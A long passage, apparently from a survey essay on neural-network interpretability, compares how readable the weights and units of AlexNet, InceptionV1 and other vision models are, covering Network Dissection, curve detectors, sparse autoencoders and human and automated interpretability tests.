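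Setting negative signals to zero also removes information. If a unit computes ReLU(A − B) from two units in the layer below, the deconvnet sends a positive signal back to A and a negative one back to B, then sets B's signal to zero. The picture therefore shows what raises the unit's activity but not what suppresses it. Ordinary gradients would keep both, and *Striving for Simplicity* notes that the deconvnet does not compute a true gradient.

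Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures by sliding a grey square over photographs. When the square covered the region shown in a channel's traced picture, that channel's activity fell sharply. This confirms that the picture shows the right part of the image, but it doesn't confirm a name such as "dog's face". In one example, covering a Pomeranian's face made the network answer "tennis ball", because the photograph also contained a ball. In another, the most active channel was a poor guide to what decided the classification, because it picked out the lettering on a car while the network's answer depended most on the wheel.

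### Dead filters and false patterns

Looking at AlexNet's weights also helped researchers improve it. Zeiler and Fergus noticed that the original first-layer filters had either very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between, and that some were "dead", with no distinct pattern. The second layer contained artefacts that they attributed to aliasing, which makes a fine pattern look coarse when the network samples it too sparsely.

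A filter that moves four pixels at a time can give fine stripes the same spacing in its output as broader ones. Suppose an image has stripes that repeat every five pixels. The filter samples it at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which fall at positions 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the stripes' cycle. The outputs that the next layer receives therefore repeat only every 20 pixels, as they would for stripes four times as wide. A filter that moves two pixels at a time takes two and a half samples per cycle, which is enough to recover the true spacing.

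Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters to 7 × 7 pixels and its step from four pixels to two. The filters became more distinctive, fewer of them were dead, and the artefacts in the second layer disappeared. They also noticed that a few filters dominated the first layer during training, and prevented this by limiting the size of each filter's weights.

| Network | Top guess wrong | Correct class not in top five |
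|---|---|---|
| Their copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Modified network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

The modified network also had full connections in the later layers, where AlexNet's are divided, so the new filters may not account for the whole improvement. But the faults were visible in the weights before anyone measured the effect of fixing them. The smaller filters were also cleaner, so a filter's readability does not depend only on its size.

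### Counting the units that have a name

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) criticizes all such pictures because the people who invented the method usually also decide what the pictures show. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced this judgment with a score that a computer can calculate for every unit.

The Broden dataset combines several existing image collections and has labels for 1,197 concepts. Most of the labels are for scenes, objects and parts of objects, and the rest are for materials, textures and 11 colours. People had marked most of these concepts pixel by pixel, so a label records exactly which part of an image shows a dog or a wheel, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

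The method then treats each unit as if its purpose were to outline one of these concepts. For unit k, it

- records the unit's activation at every position in every Broden image;
- finds the threshold T_k that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions;
- enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the labels and marks the pixels above T_k, which gives a mask M_k;
- compares the mask with the labelled area L_c of every concept c.

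The comparison uses the intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels that belong to both areas by the number that belong to at least one, summed over the data set:

IoU_{k,c} = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|.

A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score for any concept exceeds 0.04, and they name it after that concept. They rate a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its detectors cover, so ten dog detectors count as one.

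The cut-off is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 1,000 pixels, and 80 pixels belong to both, the union is 1,920 pixels and the score is about 0.042. The unit then counts as a dog detector, although 92% of the pixels it marks show something else. The cut-off can also be too strict. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels and a unit marks only 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.025, even if every marked pixel shows the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

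A unit with a single name can also be polysemantic. If a unit responds to both dogs and cars, the method keeps only the concept with the higher score. The count therefore includes any unit that matches some concept reasonably well, even if the unit also responds to others.

### AlexNet's units, layer by layer

Bau and colleagues compared their labels with people's descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. Raters had described each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most strongly, and other raters had accepted or rejected the descriptions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account by largely the same team, break the accepted units down by type:

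| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 (59%) | 126 (49%) | 247 (64%) | 258 (67%) | 194 (76%) |
| Colours and textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| Objects and parts | 2 | 22 | 122 | 144 | 130 |
| Materials and scenes | 0 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Share of these units whose automatic label raters also accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

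Of the 1,376 convolutional units, 882 (64%) had descriptions that raters accepted. This supports Olah's impression that people can make sense of quite a few units in AlexNet, at least by the naming standard. But Bau and colleagues did not apply their method to MNIST or CIFAR-10 networks, so there is no comparable figure for the models Olah ranked lower.

The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where the weights are easiest to read as pictures. Bau and colleagues explain that the colours and textures in Broden describe only a minority of first-layer units well. A low score can mean that Broden lacks the right label. For example, a filter for diagonal edges is easy to recognize when drawn, but it scores low if no label means "diagonal edge".

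Even accepted names for units may be too specific. Zhou and colleagues took AlexNets trained on ImageNet and continued training them on scenes, then did the same with networks trained on scenes first and ImageNet second. In both cases slightly more than half of the 256 fifth-layer units kept their label. Of those that changed, one went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows. When an ImageNet network learned scenes, 117 units changed. The new target was similar to the old one in shape for 47 of them, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18, and was a similar kind of object for only 13. A unit labelled "white dog" may have responded partly to pale, irregular shapes all along, just as the supposed dog's-head detector in GoogLeNet turned out to respond to fur.

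The training task also affects which units appear. An AlexNet trained on scenes had more unique detectors than one trained on ImageNet, and Bau and colleagues suggest that recognizing the objects in a scene helps a network recognize the scene. Some of this difference may come from how they count detectors. A network that distinguishes many breeds of dog might have a unit for each, but if the best match in Broden for all of them is "dog", they count as one unique detector. Networks trained without human labels, for example to put the shuffled pieces of an image back in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as input. Nearly all these networks used AlexNet or a close relative, so the architecture alone does not produce object detectors.

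Without dropout, the scene network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization greatly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets training mix the units with one another more easily, which would also fit Morcos and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10.

### AlexNet against later architectures

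Bau and colleagues ranked networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, where most object detectors appear. ResNet-152 came first, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet-161, which came second. AlexNet came last in both rankings. It is also below GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) in Olah's ordering.

However, the networks differ in how many units their last layer has. AlexNet has 256, VGG-16 has 512 and ResNet-152 has 2,048, which gives ResNet many more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first instead. They prefer the undivided count because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers. That count is a sensible measure of how much a reader could find in a network, but someone who picks a unit at random would care more about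 the share of units that have a name.

An experiment with AlexNet shows that width alone can change the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues tripled the width of its fifth layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers with an average of each channel. Accuracy on scenes fell by only about half a percentage point, while the number of unique detectors rose substantially. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Zhou and colleagues think that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that recognizing scenes may not need more concepts. AlexNet's narrow fifth layer could explain part of the gap in unique detectors between it and its successors.

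Bau and colleagues also conclude that deeper architectures appear to allow more interpretability. The ranking is consistent with this, but it includes only a few networks, and they differ in width and connections as well as depth.

### Single units or random directions

This counting assumes that the individual unit is the right thing to look at. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had challenged that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, looking at unit i means finding the images with the largest φ(x)·e_i, where e_i is 1 for that unit and 0 for the others. They replaced e_i with a random direction v, which mixes all the units, and looked at the images with the largest φ(x)·v.

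In an MNIST network, the images for single units shared features such as a round stroke at the bottom or a diagonal line, and the images for random directions shared similar features, such as a loop at the lower left. When Szegedy and colleagues repeated this with AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, both sets of images again looked meaningful. They concluded that the meaning is in the whole space of activations and that single units have no special role.

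If they are right, a named unit in AlexNet is unremarkable, because almost any mixture of units could be named too. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the fifth layer of their scene network. They applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256, and ran Network Dissection again. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased.

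The rotation loses no information. If f(x) is the layer's output and g the rest of the network, then the rotated layer computes Qf(x), and a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers:

g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated layer. They reset the fully connected layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained them. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, but it fell more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

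Both teams studied AlexNet and came to opposite conclusions, and the likeliest reason is how much of the data they considered. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images with the highest values, while Bau and colleagues scored each unit on the whole data set. Here is an example with one unit for dogs, A, and one for cars, B, rotated by 45 degrees:

| Photograph | A | B | (A + B)/√2 | (A − B)/√2 |
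|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Faint dog | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Clear car | 0 | 8 | 5.7 | −5.7 |

The mixture (A + B)/√2 ranks clear cars above faint dogs, but the photographs with its highest values all show clear dogs, so a person who looked only at those would call it a dog detector. A score over the whole data set would reveal the mistake. The other mixture is also highest for dogs, so after the rotation no unit detects cars. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found in practice that for one concept, heads, the top images of a random mixture looked highly consistent, but the mixture scored lower over the whole data set than the best single unit.

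The rotation experiment is more convincing because it measures what Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye. It does not settle the matter for every layer, since Szegedy and colleagues made their claim about a network's last feature layer and Bau and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer. It also compares units only with random mixtures, and carefully chosen mixtures could still be easier to read than units. Later, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treated features as directions that need not coincide with units, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found directions with a clear meaning to which previously unreadable units contribute. Both are compatible with Bau and colleagues' result, because units can be far easier to read than random directions even if some other directions are easier still.

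### Few units serve one class alone

Agrawal and colleagues applied a much stricter standard than Network Dissection. They looked in AlexNet for what neuroscientists call grandmother cells, which respond only to one specific thing, such as a person's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would have to respond strongly to all cats and to no other object.

They argued that looking at top images cannot establish this. If the ten images that activate a unit most strongly are all cats, the unit may still ignore most other cats. They therefore ranked all the images by the unit's activation and calculated its average precision, which takes the whole ranking into account. To calculate it, one finds the share of cats among the images up to and including each cat in the ranking, then averages these shares.

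Suppose that 10 of 100 photographs show cats. A unit that responds strongly to three ginger cats but not to the other seven might rank those three first, then the 90 photographs without cats, then the remaining cats. The share of cats among the photographs ranked so far is 1 at each of the first three cats, then 4/94, 5/95 and so on to 10/100 at the rest, so the average precision is about 0.35. Someone who looked at only the top three images could not tell this unit from a grandmother cell for cats, which would score 1.

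Agrawal and colleagues calculated this for the 256 fifth-layer units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using labelled objects from 20 everyday classes. They found a few units that resembled grandmother cells, but for most classes the network needs several units to be active together.

This is consistent with the many named units that Bau and colleagues found. Like the hypothetical animal detector on CIFAR-10, a wheel detector is easy to name but does not stand for one class, so Bau and colleagues would count it and Agrawal and colleagues would not. AlexNet's units are therefore often readable as parts of a description, while few of them stand for a finished answer. (Whether a network depends on its more selective units is a separate dispute, which *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) takes up.)

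Naming AlexNet's units does not explain how the network combines them into an answer. Agrawal and colleagues found that performance barely dropped when they replaced each activation with a record of whether it was above zero. For many purposes, then, it is enough to know which units are on, which makes the combination easier to work out.

### Units that recur across training runs

There is little point in naming a unit if its meaning is an accident of one training run. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNets from different random starting weights and looked for the same units in each. They removed the division between processors so that any grouping of units would have to arise from training. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

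Each unit in one network was matched with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated most with its own across the ImageNet validation images. The best matches had correlations close to 1, and the images that most activated the two units were nearly interchangeable. The worst had correlations of about 0.3, which means that one network had learned something that no single unit in the other represented. The range was similar in all five convolutional layers, though on average the first layer matched best and the fourth worst.

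Correlations close to 1 are hard to explain if units are arbitrary directions. If two first layers contained the same information in 96 uncorrelated units, and one layer were a random rotation of the other, the best match for a typical unit would have a correlation of only about 0.25. This is a rough guide because real units are correlated, but many of the matches are far above it. Training evidently tends to produce certain units rather than random mixtures of them, as the rotation experiment also suggests.

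The units without a good match partly support Szegedy and colleagues. Li and colleagues then allowed each unit to have several partners, and found that small groups of units in one network often correspond to small groups in another. For example, one network might use six units to describe faces and another five. Both groups would cover the same variation among faces, but their individual units would divide it differently, so at least one of the six would have no one-to-one match.

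A name for one of those six units might therefore apply only to that network, while a description of the whole group would apply to both networks. Li and colleagues did not test whether the recurring units are also the ones people can name. Bau and colleagues found that three retrained copies of their scene network had similar numbers of detectors, but the detectors themselves may differ.

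## InceptionV1 and larger networks compared with AlexNet

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is at the top of Olah's ordering. It has 6.8 million parameters, according to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). AlexNet's fully connected layers alone have more than eight times as many. InceptionV1's top guess is nevertheless correct for about 69% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 60% for Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet. After three ordinary convolutional layers, InceptionV1 divides each layer into parallel branches that apply filters of different sizes.

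Well before Olah wrote the forum comment, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) that Olah found InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet. According to Hubinger, Olah expected networks to form clearer concepts as they improved, up to about human-level performance, and then to form concepts that were clear but alien. Olah later called the graph behind this prediction a vague intuition. Researchers have since tested whether better networks are more readable, but have hardly compared InceptionV1 with AlexNet.

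### Families of units in the first five layers

In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families of units that detect similar things. They looked at images optimized to activate each unit, photographs that activate it, and the weights connecting it to adjacent layers.

| Layer | Typical families | How the network builds one of them |
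|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Striped (Gabor) filters, colour contrasts | Directly from pixels |
| conv2d1 | Edges of either polarity | From striped filters and their negatives |
| conv2d2 | Lines, corners, tiny curves | From short edge segments placed along the shape |
| mixed3a | Curves, small circles, triangles | Circles from earlier curves and a cruder circle detector |
| mixed3b | Object boundaries, spirals, fur, small heads | Boundaries from several cues, such as a change from fine to coarse texture |

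InceptionV1's first layer is messier than those of the other vision models the team had examined, perhaps because little of the training signal reached it. The case that InceptionV1 is more readable than AlexNet therefore depends mainly on what people can read in its later layers.

One second-layer family performs a computation that was hard to read in the small MNIST networks. Striped filters almost always come in pairs, f and −f, and a second-layer unit can add the two outputs:

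ReLU(f·x) + ReLU(−f·x) = |f·x|.

This unit detects the edge whichever side is dark, just as the two-pixel network for |x₁ − x₂| ignored which pixel was brighter. In InceptionV1 a reader can name both filters first and then see that the next unit accepts either one. The weights between these two layers are also easy to follow, because each pair of channels has only one. (The actual units combine several filters of similar orientation, which also lets them tolerate small shifts of the edge.)

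A unit in mixed3a that detects the absence of colour has an even simpler circuit. Nearly all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the outputs of those detectors, it computes roughly

ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂ − …),

which is positive only when the colour detectors are nearly silent. Such a unit can help to recognize black-and-white photographs.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a family of fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. This family was one of those the researchers had not expected, which is some evidence that they did not find only what they were looking for.

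Olah and colleagues call many of the other families categories of convenience, and spent only a few minutes on some units. Many units in mixed3b have no simple description. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. The circuit diagrams are also approximate in places. Some branches of the network pass their input through a narrow intermediate layer with a ReLU, and the researchers ignored the ReLU when they multiplied the weights on either side of that layer.

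Automatic labels can be wrong for these units too. The team found that Network Dissection often labeled units with objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. For example, it matched unit 372 in mixed3b with cats, but the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

### How the network detects a curve

Ten units in mixed3b respond to curves, each with its own preferred orientation. They are the most thoroughly studied units in the network. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose them partly because the interpretability community disagreed about whether units represent meaningful features. Curves are easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels for a person to trace the connections back.

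A simplified example shows how weights can build such a unit. Suppose that it reads three positions from left to right, and that the layer before it detects rising, level and falling lines at each one. To detect an arch, the unit has these weights:

- On the left, +1 for a rising line and −1 for a falling one.
- In the middle, +1 for a level line.
- On the right, +1 for a falling line and −1 for a rising one.

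Its bias is −1.

| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | Sum before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | Rising | Level | Falling | 2 |
| Pointed angle | Rising | Nothing | Falling | 1 |
| Straight level line | Level | Level | Level | 0 |
| Bowl | Falling | Level | Rising | −2 |

The real units take input from small curve detectors in mixed3a at many positions, but their responses follow much the same order. Cammarata and colleagues sorted photographs by the activation of unit 379 before its ReLU. The highest values came from clear curves in the preferred orientation, and weakly positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

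The curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in mixed3b do not. Negative weights like the ones in the example can remove this kind of response. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues read the whole algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network that people can interpret. This nearly meets Olah's standard for understanding a network.

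### Testing the curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues claimed that the ten units fire because of curves themselves, rather than something that often accompanies curves. They also claimed that the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, have no unrelated second function, and together cover all orientations.

Optimized images supported the first and third claims. Even when the researchers also optimized the images to differ from one another, every image showed a curve. But such images show only what activates a unit most strongly, so the unit could still have a second function at lower activations.

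Cammarata therefore labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly they activated unit 379. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Activation separated the labels well, and the strongest activations came overwhelmingly from curves. However, the unit fires in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most patches he labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all.

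To judge whether the rare strong activations matter, the team multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. For example, if a unit has an activation of 10 on 1% of patches and 0.1 on the rest, the 1% contributes 0.1 to the average and the rest contribute 0.099, so about half of the unit's total activity comes from that 1%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's activity.

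The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. When they visualized the mixed3a units that had influenced unit 379 on the unexplained patches, they often saw faint curves that Cammarata had missed. These visualizations are weaker evidence than the hand labels. Many of those mixed3a units are curve detectors, so a picture of what excites them will tend to contain a curve even if the photograph contains only a slightly bent edge.

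Artificial drawings provide a better test because the experimenter controls everything in them. A simple drawn curve could activate a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partly to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius. They responded less to angles than to curves, but the response grew as the corner became rounder.

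The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" is therefore a good description of what these units respond to, but it doesn't predict the exact response to a particular curve.

Cammarata and colleagues found curve detectors in every vision model they examined in detail. They also saw hints of them in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures from a modified AlexNet. The curve detectors show how much a person can work out about InceptionV1, but they probably don't explain why it is more readable than AlexNet.

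### Missing curves and polysemantic units

Tests with drawn curves showed that the ten units cover orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. One reason is that mixed3b also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and are probably polysemantic. The Circuits researchers found more obvious polysemantic units elsewhere in the network. Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Zoom in on Circuits*, a newsletter summary of their 2020 article *Zoom In*, mentions units that combine cars with dogs.

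If a network stores features as overlapping directions, some curve detectors might exist only as combinations of units. Liv Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for them in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate a layer's activations x as a sum of fixed directions, x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths f_i(x) at zero for any given input. There are usually more directions than units in the layer, so features that share units can each have their own direction.

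Gorton trained an autoencoder on each of the first five layers, with two to eight times as many directions as units. In mixed3b, some directions closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in orientations that those detectors didn't cover. The autoencoder also split the double curve detector, unit 359, into a detector for each of its two curves and a third direction that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the third direction became weaker and the two single-curve detectors became stronger, so the third direction was probably an imperfection of the autoencoder.

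Another example is unit 44 in conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not categorize. It turned out to contribute to several features, including brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. Gorton checked features on photographs from ten levels of activation, not only the strongest. She describes the work as a very early report based on examples, so it is still unknown what proportion of unreadable units this method can explain.

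She had assumed that the units behind a feature would all be in the same branch, so she trained on single branches of mixed3a and mixed3b. Later tests on the whole of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 filters had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The features most concentrated in that branch were disproportionately curve detectors, which fits the specialization that Voss and colleagues had reported. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and also found examples of superposition across layers. According to the paper, understanding the whole network will require further steps, such as automated interpretation and displays of all the features at once.

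### Predicting what a unit responds to

None of this shows that InceptionV1 is more readable than other networks, since few have received as much attention. A fair comparison has to give people the same task on every network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced such a task:

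1. The participant sees one set of reference images that activate a unit strongly and another set that activate it weakly or suppress it.
2. Two new photographs appear, one of which activates the unit much more than the other.
3. The participant chooses the photograph that they think activates it more.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A person who understood what the unit detects should do much better, even if they couldn't put it into words.

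With optimized images as references, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, give or take 4 percentage points. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with ordinary photographs. This was true of both experts and laypeople, and of both randomly chosen and hand-picked visualizations. With only one reference image, accuracy was about 65% for an optimized image and higher for a photograph.

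The result is a problem for feature visualization, which is meant to isolate what a unit responds to. The photographs may have helped more partly because the task itself uses photographs. If a unit detects fur, nine photographs of furry animals look more like the correct answer than nine abstract images of fur texture do. The experiment measures how well people predict the unit's response to photographs, and someone could do this well by recognizing animals without noticing the fur.

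Optimized images can also misrepresent what a unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues cite *Don't trust your eyes*, a 2023 paper by Geirhos and others that demonstrated that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable. For example, a unit's activation could be the strength of any curve in the image (at most 1) plus ten times the strength of a fine chequered pattern that no photograph contains. In photographs, the unit would respond only to curves, but optimization would produce the chequered pattern. Constraints that favour natural-looking images make this less likely but don't rule it out. This problem affects the evidence for the curve detectors less, because that evidence also includes photographs and drawings.

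### Nine networks and no gain from scale

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the same task to compare nine ImageNet networks, from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters. They varied the architecture, the number of training images (about one million or 400 million) and whether training included adversarial examples. Larger networks might be more readable because they have more units and so less need to store several features in the same unit.

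The researchers tested 767 units, choosing each by picking a random layer and then a random unit within it. They left out the first layers, whose filters a person can inspect directly. In each of 40 trials, a participant saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images. More than 1,900 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

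With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all the networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest architectures tested, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. Networks that made more human-like decisions were not more readable either, which counts against the prediction that Hubinger attributed to Olah.

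Optimized images were less helpful than photographs for every network where the team tested both. They helped more for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, which fits Tsipras and colleagues' earlier finding that adversarially trained networks have clearer gradients. GoogLeNet may have had an advantage in the tests with optimized images, because researchers had developed the visualization method largely on that network. The team adjusted the most important settings for each network but could not revisit every choice.

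The scores of around 80% also apply only to the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. The researchers repeated the experiment on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and it fell close to chance when they were optimized images. Units that were easy to predict in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

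The researchers found that a unit's activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak of strong ones. This makes it less likely that the strongest activations had a different cause from the moderate ones, which would have made the reference images irrelevant. However, two unrelated features could still activate a unit to similar degrees and leave no second peak. Either way, most people who could predict a unit's response at the extremes knew much less about how it usually behaves. Cammarata's 800 labels were meant to show how one curve detector usually behaves.

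### An automated score for 835 networks

Human experiments are expensive. By the 2023 team's estimate, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test image q and a set of reference images E. For each test image, the program calculates how much closer it is to the strongly activating set E⁺ than to the weakly activating set E⁻:

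Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

The probability of choosing the correct image q⁺ over the wrong one q⁻ is then

p = σ(α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))),

where σ is the logistic function and α is a constant that the team fitted to human answers. If q⁺ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to the two sets, and q⁻ has 0.3 to both, the difference is 0.4. With α = 10, for illustration, p would be about 0.98. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

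The scores correlated at 0.80 with human performance on individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows. To test whether the scores could predict new results, the researchers selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and asked 236 people to do the task. People did much better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and much worse on the low-scoring ones.

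The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average, about 0.91, and the lowest averages were around 0.80. Most of the difference between networks came from their least readable units, since the best units scored about the same in every network. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Within networks, wider layers tended to score higher, as one would expect if narrow layers had to store more features in superposition. But the researchers warn that other differences, such as depth, could be responsible.

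GoogLeNet's lead is narrow. It scored 0.908, while one version of ResNet-34 scored 0.904 and was nearly four percentage points more accurate. A high score can also come from simple units. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, it was most readable by this measure after a single pass through the training data, when it had barely learned to classify photographs. Its average score was then about 0.93, above GoogLeNet's, and it fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that early training produces detectors for colours and simple shapes, which the network later replaces with more complex ones.

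### AlexNet is missing from these comparisons

These results support Olah's high ranking of InceptionV1, but they don't show that it belongs above AlexNet, because neither study evaluated AlexNet. The 835 networks came almost entirely from a popular software library, and the ones most closely related to AlexNet are versions of VGG with 11 to 19 layers. The paper uses AlexNet only as part of an older measure of image similarity, which the researchers tried as an alternative.

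The trend across the other networks doesn't support Olah's order either. The less accurate networks in the sample tend to be more readable, which suggests that AlexNet should score higher than GoogLeNet. This prediction is weak, because the correlation is only moderate and AlexNet is less accurate than nearly all the networks in the sample. In the one direct comparison, Network Dissection scored AlexNet below GoogLeNet, though perhaps partly because AlexNet's last convolutional layer is narrow.

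This gap would be easy to fill. Scoring all the units in a network takes one graphics processor less than an hour on average, and the researchers have published their code. A comparison should also include less extreme photographs, because the easy version of the task could miss a difference in how the units usually behave.

### Sparse autoencoders and newer measures

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also scored directions from sparse autoencoders. In one GoogLeNet layer, the original units averaged 0.912, and the directions did about equally well. In a less readable ResNet-50 layer, the units averaged 0.854, while the directions averaged up to 0.922 in an autoencoder with ten times as many directions as units. The average was highest when about 41 directions were active at a time and dropped to 0.892 when 233 were.

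The result for GoogLeNet seems to conflict with Gorton's because the two studies looked at different things. Gorton found features that were missing from the list of units and separated features that shared a unit. An average score doesn't rise just because another curve detector is found. A polysemantic unit may not lower the score much either, if the photographs that activate it most all show the same feature.

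A measure of readability could treat these problems separately. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one score, clarity, for how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and another, polysemanticity, for whether they contain several distinct themes. Nine photographs with nothing in common would have low clarity. Five photographs of dogs and four of cars would also lack a single clear theme, but should have high polysemanticity because a person could name both themes. The researchers calculated the scores from representations of the images' meaning and compared them with human judgments in user studies.

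## What makes weights and neurons readable: the cases compared

The table below compares the networks by the three standards of readability, with the kind of evidence for each entry in brackets.

| Network | Weights look like something | Units have names | Someone has written down and tested the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | Yes, blurred digits (plots) | No hidden units | All of it (formula, attack calculated from the weights) |
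| Softmax regression, CIFAR-10 | Partly, as in the two-headed horse (plots) | No hidden units | All of it (formula) |
| One or two hidden ReLU layers, MNIST | Mostly irregular patches (plots) | Few (plots, no count) | Only after pruning (graph, one reader's account) |
| Bilinear layer, MNIST | Eigenvectors do after training with noise (plots) | Some eigenvectors (plots, strongest images) | Nearly all of it (algebra, masks) |
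| Small convolutional networks, MNIST | Single-weight filters in one network (comparison of training runs) | 79 of 200 units in another (ablation) | The last hidden layer of that network (causal scrubbing) |
| Fully connected networks, CIFAR-10 | Local after a sparsity penalty (plots) | No evidence | None |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | First-layer edges and colours (plots) | Unclear (class selectivity, which misses edges) | None |
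| AlexNet | First-layer stripes and colours (plots) | 64% of convolutional units in one copy (raters) | None |
| InceptionV1 | First layer, though messy (plots) | Many in the early layers (visualizations, photographs) | The curve detectors (drawings, circuit rebuilt by hand) |

Further down the table, more units have names, but people have written down less of the computation. Except for softmax regression, Olah's ordering mostly follows how many units have names.

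The evidence also differs from row to row, and no column is based on the same test throughout. The evidence for the MNIST networks is mostly plots that researchers judged by eye, while raters and paid participants judged hundreds of units in the ImageNet networks.

### The curve behind the ordering

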